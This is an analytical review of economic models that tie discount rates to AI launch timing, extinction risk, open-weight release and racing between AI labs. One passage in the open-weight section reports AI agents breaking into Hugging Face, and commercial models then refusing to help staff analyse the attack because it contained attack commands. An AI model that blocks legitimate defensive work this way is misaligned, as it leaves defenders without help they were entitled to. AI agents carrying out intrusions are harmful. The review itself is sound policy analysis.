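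People's interests also conflict in ways that an average doesn't show. At k = 10% and equal quality, the threshold for somebody with ten years left is 50% without discounting and 43% at a 3% rate, while for somebody with 60 years left it is 14% and 11%. The number of years a person has left therefore affects the threshold much more than the choice between those two rates. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

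### Objections

The most common complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider the interests of existing people the correct standard all things considered, only one part of a more plausible view. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. The critic replied, correctly, that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom's model counts no loss if all later generations vanish, so it can't be used to work out what someone who cares a little about them should do.

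Even a little concern for later generations changes the result. Another reader suggested asking what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with equal quality and no discounting, people who care only about their own lifespan should launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%, for a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they accept about 819 years instead, they can wait 19.6 years, by which time the risk is 6%. They give up fairly little for a large drop in risk because their life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum.

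Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for haste while disowning the recommendation. Bostrom states that the analysis supports no particular policy, but some of his table headings call the break-even figures "acceptable AI-risk". A risk at which life expectancy merely breaks even is not acceptable in any ordinary sense. The calculation treats a 44% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 44% of the population, and hardly anyone would agree to the latter.

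Haggstrom is also right that the paper favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk in some cases, but these cases depend on the discount rate. With equal quality and no safety progress, launching at a 95% risk is better without discounting, but at a 1.5% discount rate the best choice is never to launch.

His deeper objection is about preferences. He expects that most people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, though a believable one. Impatience can't explain such a refusal, because in the now-or-never model with equal quality, a 1% limit would require a discount rate of about 240% a year. People who refuse must either care about something the model omits, such as their descendants or the survival of humanity, or not believe in the promised benefits.

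Haggstrom would also require the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that a surgical patient makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform a choice whoever has the right to make it. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but the comparison with surgery fails in an important way, because a patient applies his own discount rate to his own life, while a developer who launches applies a single rate to everyone's.

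Recalculating the delay every year won't postpone the launch for ever as long as the risk falls as forecast, even if each year's population again has 40 years left on average. The threshold stays the same while the risk falls towards it. If the risk is 50% today and the delay is 9.4 years, next year the risk will be 45% and the delay 8.4 years. The delay will stay at 9.4 years only if safety research doesn't lower the risk and each new estimate is still 50%.

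A milder form of the problem remains. As the people alive at the start grow older, their threshold rises from 19% when they have 40 years left to 24% when they have 30 (at k = 10%, equal quality and no discounting). Recalculating the threshold for a population that includes newborns keeps it at 19%, which adds about 2.3 years of waiting that the original group wouldn't choose.

Bostrom notes that people often discount the near future much more steeply than the far future. This could lead to endless delay, because they may agree to a launch in ten years and then postpone it each time the date arrives. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but considers it a real concern if one dominant company or an international body controlled the date.

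## How do models that count future generations respond to the rate?

Unlike Bostrom, economists who study AI and extinction usually count future generations. They imagine a planner who adds up the welfare of everyone, including people not yet born, and chooses between fast growth with a risk of extinction and ordinary growth without that risk.

The planner's choice depends on a discount rate on welfare, which corresponds to δ in the Ramsey rule, and on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If η is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. If η is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, no matter how much consumption grows. Most estimates of η for individuals are above 1.

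### How long should a planner run a risky AI?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) first asks how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a yearly risk of extinction. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep the higher consumption forever. The future is then worth 1/ρ times the welfare of a single year, where ρ is the discount rate. This factor is the same however long the AI runs, so the discount rate doesn't affect the choice of how long to run it.

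The planner should keep the AI running as long as

v < g/h

where g is the growth it brings, h is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth some $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a head. At 10% growth and a 1% risk, the AI should run until v reaches 10.

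How long that takes depends on η. With log utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With η at 2, a rise of 57% is enough, so the AI runs for 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/h is only 5, and the planner never switches the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures. He also points out that poorer people would be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

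This version assumes that growth stops when the AI stops running. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), spreads the risk over time and lets the economy grow at 2% a year without AI. With η just above 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

### A single gamble on faster growth

Jones's second model does depend on the discount rate. AI now brings a one-time risk of extinction, and if people survive it, consumption becomes infinite at once. Without AI, consumption grows at g0 = 2% a year and people die at a rate of m = 1% a year. Births at rate b add people whose welfare counts, so the planner in effect discounts at ρ - b. If AI leaves the death rate unchanged, the highest acceptable risk is

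1/(1 + (η - 1)v) × 1/(1 + (η - 1)g0/(ρ - b + m))

The first fraction doesn't contain the discount rate, and the second is never more than 1. With η at 2 and v at 6, the first is one-seventh, so the planner would refuse any risk above about 14%, whatever the discount rate.

The table shows the highest acceptable risk in this model. Jones calculated the rows for -0.45% and 1%, and the other rows come from his formulas. A negative rate means the birth rate is higher than ρ.

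| ρ - b | η = 1.01, same death rate | η = 2, same death rate | η = 2, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.45% | 91% | 3% | 91% |
| 0% | 92% | 5% | 52% |
| 1% | 93% | 7% | 30% |
| 3% | 94% | 10% | 21% |
| 5% | 94% | 11% | 18% |

If AI affects only consumption, η matters far more than the discount rate. Raising η from 1.01 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from over 90% to 11% or less in every row, while varying the discount rate across its whole range moves it by only a few percentage points. A higher rate slightly raises the acceptable risk, because infinite consumption helps most in the early years, before ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling on utility.

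In the last column, by contrast, the discount rate matters a great deal. The ceiling on consumption doesn't apply to longer lives, and halving the death rate while births continue as before permanently raises population growth. The gain keeps building up, so a patient planner values it more.

Jones tests whether this result depends on endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan, the population only doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount accepts a risk of up to 50%. A planner who doesn't discount can therefore still accept a very large risk without endless population growth, but the increase from 50% to 91% comes from that growth.

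A later version of the model, as Houlden describes it, discounts future generations at one rate and lets individuals discount their own later years at another. If births are the same with and without AI, the rate for generations cancels out. In that case, if people discount their own later years at 1% a year and extra consumption is worth almost nothing to them, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of up to 25%.

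The acceptable risk also depends on how the planner values population size. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony, models a case in which AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2%. The acceptable risk is 52% if each extra person counts in full, but 8% in a version of the model where extra people, like extra consumption, add less and less value.

### How much should society spend on safety?

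Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given. In his main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With η at 2 and counting only people alive today, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years.

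Jones uses a discount factor of 0.99 a year throughout. Solving his equation with other factors gives 16.9% of GDP with no discounting and 11.4% at a factor of 0.95, a discount rate of about 5%. The effect is modest because he takes the value of a remaining life, $10 million, from figures US agencies use. That value already reflects any impatience people feel about their own later years, so the discount factor applies only to the ten years before the danger arrives.

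The curve matters little here for the same reason. Lowering η from 2 to 1 raises spending only to about 18% of GDP. The assumed risk matters more. Spending rises from 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5% to 23.2% at a risk of 2%. In ten million simulations with varied inputs, average spending was 8.1% of GDP, but the best amount was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

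This model gives future generations a separate weight instead of lowering the discount rate to account for them. If the planner adds one future population as large as today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. No change in the discount rate could raise spending that much, because even a rate of zero adds no new people to the calculation.

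### What do the doom tables show?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) tests the widest set of discount rates, from 0.2% to 5%, with values of η from 0.7 to 2. It compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 5% to 40% a year after AI takes over economic decisions. These are some of its results for AI-driven growth of 30%.

| Planner's limit | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
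| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, η = 1 | 267 years | 85 | 42 | 30 |
| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, η = 1.5 | 3,567 years | 613 | 196 | 118 |
| Highest risk of immediate extinction, η = 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| Highest risk of immediate extinction, η = 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Highest risk of extinction in year 50, η = 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.35% | 1.2% | 3.3% |

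The discount rate has its largest effect when extinction comes late. Raising the rate from 0.2% to 5% increases the acceptable risk of extinction in year 50 about fortyfold. For immediate extinction, η matters more than the discount rate, and it also determines whether a higher rate raises or lowers the acceptable risk. With log utility (η = 1), the gain from faster growth gets larger every year, so a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk. With η at 1.5, the gain is largest early on and soon shrinks, as in Jones's second model, so a lower rate reduces the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner write as if a lower rate always raised the acceptable risk of immediate extinction, but their figures show this only when η is 1 or less.

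The effect of faster AI-driven growth also depends on η. At a 3% discount rate, increasing growth from 5% to 40% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 9% to 53% with log utility (η = 1), but only from 0.1% to 0.3% with η at 1.5.

The 0.28% limit, the paper's best-known type of result, depends on an assumption unrelated to the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence level at which life is worth nothing, and their tables match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that level. That number looks like a yearly income in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar. With η at 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so even infinite consumption could justify a risk of no more than 0.5%.

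The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. With Jones's valuation and the same growth rates, discount rate and η, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. It would range from 4% to 16% across the four discount rates. The value placed on a year of life therefore matters more here than the choice of discount rate, and much of η's apparent effect comes from the way that value changes with η.

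Growiec and Prettner also ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the danger. They report this share only for log utility, and the figures are again for 30% growth.

| Danger removed | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction in year 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 92% | 27% |
| 10% risk of immediate extinction | nearly 100% | 98% | 87% | 81% |
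| 1% risk of immediate extinction and 1% in year 50 | 96% | 52% | 25% | 18% |

Impatience lowers the willingness to pay even when the danger is immediate. For a probability p of immediate extinction, the share works out as

1 - e^(-p(ln C + g/ρ))

where C is today's consumption relative to subsistence and g is AI-driven growth. The payments continue for ever, so discounting shrinks them along with the welfare that extinction would destroy. But much of that welfare lies in the later, richer years, while the sacrifice of a fixed share costs the same amount of welfare every year. A higher rate therefore reduces the loss more than the cost of preventing it. At 30% growth, g/ρ falls from 30 at a 1% rate to 6 at a 5% rate. Without growth, the discount rate would make no difference to the payment.

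The first row falls so steeply because a loss in year 100 has a weight of 5% at a 3% rate and less than 1% at a 5% rate.

### Can faster progress lower the total risk?

All these models treat fast growth as the dangerous choice, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner question that in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They suppose that each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe. If people pass through a level with a 1% yearly risk in 25 years instead of 50, the chance of catastrophe during that period falls from 39% to 22%. As long as later technology is safe enough to make long-term survival possible, moving faster lowers the total risk. This argument doesn't use a discount rate because it concerns the probability of survival, not the value of what survives.

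Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. A richer society gives up more, since extra consumption is worth less to it and the future it protects is worth more. The hazard may therefore rise and then fall. If η is high enough, it falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. They argue that such a policy generally strengthens the case for speed, whatever the planner's discount rate. Whether safety arrives thus depends more on η than on the discount rate, though a patient planner would still give up more consumption for safety at any given time.

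The result applies to technology as a whole and transfers poorly to a single release. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves with time rather than with technology, so speeding up technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. They also consider dangers from individual experiments. If an experiment is equally risky whenever it takes place, running it sooner doesn't change the risk, but never running it removes the risk. Releasing a new kind of AI system looks more like such an experiment than like general technological progress.

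### Why can a rate near zero justify almost any delay?

Houlden mentions Damon Binder's model of AGI deployment as an alternative to Jones's. A simple timing rule shows why the choice of model matters. Suppose that a successful launch would make civilisation safe for good, and that until then it faces a background hazard of h a year from other causes, such as nuclear war. A planner who cares only about reaching the safe future should wait until the yearly proportional improvement in the chance of a successful launch falls to h. A planner who also discounts at a yearly rate ρ should wait only until it falls to h + ρ.

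For a launch risk p that falls at a rate k, the improvement is kp/(1 - p), so the release threshold is

p = (h + ρ)/(k + h + ρ)

This has the same form as the limit for an infinitely good outcome in Bostrom's model, but it uses the background hazard instead of the individual death rate because new members of a civilisation replace those who die.

The next table gives the best delay for an illustrative launch risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

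| Discount rate | Background hazard 0.001% a year | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85 years | 39 years | 17 years |
| 1% | 17 years | 16 years | 11 years |
| 3% | 7.7 years | 7.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 5% | 4.1 years | 3.9 years | 2.9 years |

At a 3% or 5% discount rate, the background hazard hardly changes how long the planner waits unless the hazard is large. At a zero rate, the hazard is the planner's only reason to stop waiting, and without it the planner would wait as long as any launch risk remained to be removed.

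The argument for delay depends on a long and safe future after launch. A year's delay loses about one year of a better life, while a reduction in the launch risk saves that fraction of the entire future. If the future is worth a million years, cutting the risk by one in a million is enough to offset the lost year. But if a hazard of 0.5% a year remains after launch, the future is worth only 200 years even without discounting, and the same delay has to cut the risk by half a percentage point. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. A future of 870,000 years would be possible only if nearly all the man-made danger disappeared. For related reasons, Growiec and Prettner (2025) treat extinction risk as an indispensable part of the discount rate in *The Paradox of Doom*.

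Delay is less attractive in Houlden's growth model. He considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk of running an AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, when the AI would bring 30% growth. The pause raises welfare only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The gain is at most 3.27% of the value of the future. In his other cases the pause does harm because it postpones the growth. He also calculated the best length of pause and found that a lower discount rate made it much longer, but only at low η. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code for that calculation. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in some cases where the original found none, so his claim that the discount rate matters only at low η is unreliable.

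### One planner and one decision

In most of these models a single planner chooses for everyone, and no rival can launch first. Jones sets aside how anyone could shut AI down. He accepts that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and says that calculations like his apply from then on. In his 2025 paper he adds that AI laboratories create huge negative externalities, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

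Repeating the decision is a problem even without rivals. harsimony, who calls collective choice about AI "a big if", notes that a society willing to take large risks repeatedly is sure to be ruined. Three gambles, each at Jones's 30% risk limit, leave a 34% chance of survival. A planner who expected the later gambles would value the future less from the start, and none of the one-time limits includes this effect.

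Growiec and Prettner come closest to modelling the people who would decide. They expect the choice to be made by a few political leaders and company heads, who probably fear extinction less than the public does and may be under pressure from competitors. They think their results for η of 1 or less partly account for this. But a lower η changes only how much risk the decision-maker will accept, not what happens if that person declines and somebody else goes ahead. Growiec and Prettner also say that a country that solved the problem at home would still fail if China and others didn't cooperate.

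## Does holding a model back reduce risk if others can get one anyway?

Holding a model back delays people only until they can get the same capability another way. A well-funded spy agency might steal the model's weights or train an imitation on its outputs, and anyone can wait for a competitor to publish something similar. If the attackers a developer fears would find a substitute within a year, holding the model back delays them by a year at most. The value of that delay and the value of what everyone else loses by going without the model both depend on the discount rate.

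### Who finds a substitute first?

Commey compares keeping a model on the developer's own servers with publishing its weights, and divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes. Defenders, such as the many people who maintain and protect software, can too, but often have fewer ways to find them. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.

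Each group that looks for an alternative model obtains an adequate one at a yearly rate λ, called its substitution rate. This rate doesn't depend on how long the group has waited, so the expected wait is 1/λ years. Commey assumes rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, though nobody has measured either. These rates give expected waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

A group that finds a substitute at time T has access from then on, which is worth e^(-ρT)/ρ in discounted years. Averaging over the possible values of T gives what Commey calls discounted access exposure:

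λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This equals 1/ρ - 1/(λ + ρ), the value of permanent access minus the discounted wait. Under restraint, adversaries therefore have an advantage over defenders of

1/(λ_D + ρ) - 1/(λ_S + ρ)

where S stands for sophisticated adversaries and D for defenders. The advantage is positive whenever adversaries find substitutes faster, whatever the discount rate. Its size does depend on the rate. With Commey's values it is 0.36 discounted years at 2% and 0.18 at 35%. If defenders needed ten years on average, it would be 7.3 years at 2% and 1.5 at 35%.

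Another version uses no discount rate and measures how much release adds to each group's chance of having the capability at a chosen date. If the model were held back, 15% of adversaries and 25% of defenders would still lack the capability after two years, so release adds more to the defenders' chance. But someone has to choose the date, much as someone has to choose the period for a risk threshold. The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries wait five years on average and defenders eight months, so after one year release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' chance as to the defenders'.

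Neither calculation is enough to decide whether to publish. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so release gives them nearly the whole capability. The faster group may also do more with whatever it gets.

### The threshold substitution rate

Release lets adversaries start doing harm at once. Restraint postpones the start until they find a substitute, so a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the harm's present value happens anyway. The larger that share, the less restraint achieves. Let θ be the share at which release and restraint break even. Setting λ/(λ + ρ) equal to θ and solving for λ gives the release threshold:

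λ* = ρθ/(1 - θ)

Release is better if adversaries find substitutes at a rate above λ*, and restraint is better if the rate is below it. There is no threshold if θ is below 0 or at least 1. If θ is below 0, release is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute. If θ is 1 or more, restraint is better however fast they would find one.

Everything else in the comparison goes into θ. For a release with safeguards, Commey's illustrative values give

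θ = [1.049 × 0.70/(0.70 + ρ) + 0.38ρ - 0.254] / 1.10

if one unit of capability causes one unit of harm in an adversary's hands and prevents one unit in a defender's. That last assumption is an addition, since Commey's baseline includes no values for it.

- The 1.10 is the yearly harm that adversaries do with the model.
- The 1.049 is the yearly harm that defenders prevent once they have a substitute, and 0.70/(0.70 + ρ) is the share of that protection they would get under restraint.
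- The 0.38 is the irreversibility cost of publishing weights, which counts as 0.38ρ a year.
- The -0.254 combines the terms that don't depend on the discount rate. Adversaries' harm (1.10) and added opportunistic misuse (0.211) count against release, while defenders' protection after release (1.305) and other benefits (0.26) count for it.

The discount rate appears in front of the threshold formula, in the defenders' share and in the yearly cost of irreversibility. Commey reports no thresholds for these values, so the table shows thresholds calculated from the formulas at several rates.

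| Discount rate | θ | Threshold substitution rate | Longest expected wait at which release is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.70 | 0.05 a year | 21 years |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.10 | 9.6 years |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.18 | 5.7 years |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| 35% | 0.53 | 0.39 | 2.6 years |

Commey uses a discount rate of 35% throughout and doesn't defend it. At 2%, a planner would publish the weights even if adversaries needed two decades to find a substitute, but at 35% the planner would publish only if adversaries needed less than about two and a half years. If adversaries need four years on average, release is the better choice at rates below about 17%, and restraint is better above that.

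The direction is easier to understand with the same terms in a different order. Relative to restraint, release is worth

0.305/ρ + 1.049/(0.70 + ρ) - 1.10/(λ + ρ) - 0.38

The first term is a permanent gain, because more defenders use the published model than would ever use substitutes. The second is protection during the years when defenders would otherwise have been waiting for a substitute, and the third is harm during the years when adversaries would otherwise have been waiting for one. The table gives the four terms for adversaries with an expected wait of four years.

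| Discount rate | Lasting gain | Earlier protection | Earlier harm | One-time loss | Net value of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.3 | 1.5 | -4.1 | -0.4 | +12.3 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 1.3 | -3.1 | -0.4 | +0.8 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.2 | -2.4 | -0.4 | -0.1 |
| 35% | 0.9 | 1.0 | -1.8 | -0.4 | -0.3 |

Restraint prevents harm mostly in the first few years, while the lasting gain from release is spread over all later years. A higher discount rate shrinks that gain more than it shrinks the harm, so it favours restraint, as in the earlier example of a loss that comes at release.

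### How far to trust the threshold

The case for release at low discount rates depends on that lasting gain, but a model probably won't stay useful forever. Suppose a newer system makes this one irrelevant after five years, ending all its yearly benefits and harms. Against adversaries who face a four-year wait, holding the model back is then better at every discount rate. At 2%, the effects would have to last almost ten years for release to be better.

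The result also depends on how harmful the adversaries are. If each unit of their capability does twice as much damage, the longest wait at which release is better than restraint falls from 21 years to 8.7 at a 2% discount rate, and from 2.6 years to about 11 months at 35%. With Commey's own substitution rate for adversaries, 0.95 a year, doubling the damage lowers the discount rate below which release is better from about 95% to about 28%.

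A higher discount rate can even favour release. Suppose opportunistic misuse is at the top of the widest range Commey considers, and defenders need five years to find a substitute while adversaries need 15 months. Release then causes a small lasting yearly loss, but the earlier protection it gives defenders is worth a lot. Release is better only at rates between about 3.5% and 58%, where it breaks even.

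There is little evidence on how long the waits are. According to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, the leading open-weight systems of July 2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. If the wait were that short, the substitution rate would be between 1.7 and 3 a year, far above every threshold in the table. But Commey, who reports the finding, warns against treating this lag as the wait. The lag compares release dates, and an actor may need much longer to put a published model to use. The developer of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model released in July 2026, recommends running it on at least 64 accelerator chips, which a small hospital is unlikely to own.

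Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But a single foreign release could give both groups a substitute on the same day, and holding the model back would then have delayed both equally.

Defenders can lose access even to models that are on sale. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. This is a single case, and it supports keeping a vetted model ready for emergencies at least as much as it supports publishing the strongest one.

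### When the adversary already has one

If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding another doesn't weaken that state, so the harm from adversaries drops out of the comparison. That leaves a one-time loss at release (the irreversibility cost) and a lasting yearly gain, which is better defence and other benefits minus opportunistic misuse. As in the earlier example of this kind, the break-even rate is the yearly gain divided by the irreversibility cost, and release is better at any lower rate. With Commey's values, counting only the lasting gain, the break-even rate is 0.305/0.38, or about 80%, so no plausible discount rate would favour withholding the model.

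The irreversibility cost is probably the least certain number in the model, though, and it has to cover every lasting loss from copies that nobody can recall. If it were 10 units instead of 0.38, the break-even rate would be 3%. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 units would be enough to raise the cost to 10.

Raising the irreversibility cost to 5 units also changes the earlier thresholds. At a 2% discount rate, the threshold substitution rate rises only from 0.05 to 0.07 a year, but at 10% there is no longer a threshold, because restraint is better however fast adversaries find substitutes.

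### Giving defenders the model first

A developer could also give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights later. The head start helps only if those defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. If they need 1/μ years on average, the chance of success in a window of τ years is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 - e^(-(μ + λ_S)τ))

Commey assumes that selected defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5). A one-year window then succeeds 70% of the time. An endless window succeeds only 72% of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders needed two years and adversaries three months, an endless window would succeed 11% of the time.

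In Commey's full model, where a wide gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm, the best policy at the baseline is a window of 1.72 years, with immediate release with safeguards a close second. But this ranking depends on the 35% discount rate, which Commey holds fixed while varying thirteen other inputs. Rerunning the formulas with only the discount rate changed shows that immediate release is better than any window at rates below about 22%, and that at 5% every extra month of waiting makes the outcome worse.

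A defender-first window postpones the loss from irreversibility. Delaying that loss of 0.38 units by a year reduces its present value by 0.112 units at a 35% discount rate and by 0.019 at 5%. The reduction at 35% is larger than the 0.10 units a year that Commey subtracts for delay, while the reduction at 5% offsets less than a fifth of it. The model's result in favor of a window therefore comes partly from an assumed rate that most governments would find far too high for a public decision.

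### How competition changes the release date

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, models competing firms deciding when to release systems that get better and safer with more development time. In its worked example, a system's quality after t years is 1 - e^(-γt), where γ is the speed of improvement and a quality of 1 means a perfect system. The harm from release is the square of the gap between the system's quality and 1.

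A lone firm waits until quality is growing by no more, in proportion, than its discount rate r. That happens at

t = (1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r)

With γ at 1, the firm releases after 3.5 years at a 3% discount rate, 2.4 years at 10% and 1.35 years at 35%. Quality at release is 97%, 91% and 74% respectively. Harm depends on the square of the shortfall in quality, so it is about 80 times as great at a 35% rate as at 3%.

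A higher discount rate brings release forward in Qi's model, whereas in Commey's it mostly favours restraint. Qi's firm improves its product by waiting, and a more impatient firm stops sooner. In Commey's model, the AI system is already finished, and publishing it causes harm now in exchange for a lasting gain, which a higher rate discounts more heavily.

Qi then adds a second firm and gives 70% of the market to whichever releases first. Qi concludes that both firms release early, at 0.38 years with a 10% discount rate, but this isn't an equilibrium. If both release then, each gets half the market and a payoff of about 0.153, while a firm that lets its rival go first and releases at 2.4 years gets 0.215, so each would rather wait. Qi's first lemma also rules out simultaneous release. The payoffs instead support an outcome in which one firm releases at 0.38 years, the other releases at 2.4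 years, and both get the same payoff.

With that correction, and Qi's formula for a planner who also counts the harm, the release dates in years are as follows.

| Discount rate | First firm in a race | Lone firm, or second firm in a race | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.48 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 35% | 0.24 | 1.35 | 1.8 |

The discount rate affects release timing much less when firms compete. Cutting it from 35% to 3% makes a lone firm wait more than two years longer, but delays the first release in a race by only about three months. An impatient firm with no rival waits much longer to release than a patient firm that fears one.

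Qi also claims that a mandatory waiting period between announcing a model and releasing it makes models worse, because firms stop development earlier to announce first. The proof doesn't support this. A fixed delay multiplies the payoffs from leading and from following by the same discount factor, which cancels, so firms announce when they would otherwise have released, and the public gets the same models later. A waiting period could still do harm in other ways.

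### Private and social discount rates

Qi gives firms and the planner the same discount rate, which leaves out what may be the largest difference between them. Suppose a lone firm uses 35%, the return its investors demand, and the planner uses 3%. The firm releases after 1.35 years, while the planner would wait 3.6 years, almost 2.3 years longer. Changing only the firm's rate to 3% closes 96% of the gap. If the firm is first made to count the harm, the same rate change closes 80% of the original gap. If harm weighs ten times as much, the rate accounts for between 53% and 81% of the gap, depending on which change is made first.

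A tax that made firms pay for the harm they cause wouldn't delay release until the planner's date if firms kept discounting at 35%, because they would still put too little value on what a longer wait would add. A quality standard for release avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the firm's discount rate, though a regulator would need some discount rate to decide how high to set the standard.

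A high private discount rate has the opposite effect on decisions about open weights. In the example with a four-year wait, a company that discounts at 35% keeps the model on its servers, while a planner who discounts at 3% publishes the weights. A company that applied its cost of capital to both decisions could therefore launch a hosted product too early and publish weights too rarely.

However, few companies consider everyone's benefits and harms when deciding whether to release open weights. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription income whether or not it delays any attacker, which can lead to too much restraint. A company trailing its rivals may show too little restraint if it publishes weights to undercut their products while other people are harmed by misuse. These motives could easily affect the decision more than any difference in discount rates.

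### What can one lab achieve alone?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the single-lab model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to three competing labs. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

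In the main scenario, racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. Gan uses the 75% figure, a judgement by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as an illustration.

In this model, holding back reduces risk even if other labs carry on, because each lab is a separate source of danger. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, which binds every lab, the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule achieves. The lab's rivals slow down a little in response, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%, but they still race.

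The model discounts at 0.25% a month, about 3% a year, from the date each lab finishes. Gan expresses the incentive to hurry as a hurdle, the reduction in total hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For three racing labs, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.50 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, no lab can get ahead, so the hurdle is just the discount rate.

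Only the 3% row below is Gan's. The others change the discount rate and keep the strength of the contest the same.

| Discount rate per year | Hurdle under a common rule | Hurdle in a race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% a month | 7.5% a month |
| 3% | 0.25% | 8.3% |
| 7% | 0.58% | 9.3% |
| 35% | 2.9% | 16.3% |

Even if labs did not discount the future, they would still have nine-tenths of their incentive to race. But when all labs follow a common rule, raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% more than doubles the threshold.

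Gan's other results show how much risk the labs would accept if they decided together at higher discount rates. At 9% a year, a common rule sets the same hurdle that Gan calculates for labs without a prize to win, and the labs would accept a 12% risk of catastrophe. At 33% a year, it sets the same hurdle as for labs that count all of their own danger, and they would accept a 33% risk. Labs that agreed on a common pace and discounted at 33% would thus accept less than half the risk that racing labs accept at 3%. But even the common rule counts only what the labs could lose, and a planner who also counted everyone else's losses would go slower.

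The discount rate matters more if the danger is smaller. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7% a month. It would fall by a further 0.75 percentage points if labs didn't discount, which would remove over two-fifths of the incentive to hurry. Gan also assumed the strength of the contest, choosing it so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research rather than measuring it from company behaviour.

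Voluntary promises have little effect in this model unless they limit speed and bind every lab. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the pace of development. Gan concludes that the accord would not change the speed of the race, though the audits might lower risk by increasing safety work.
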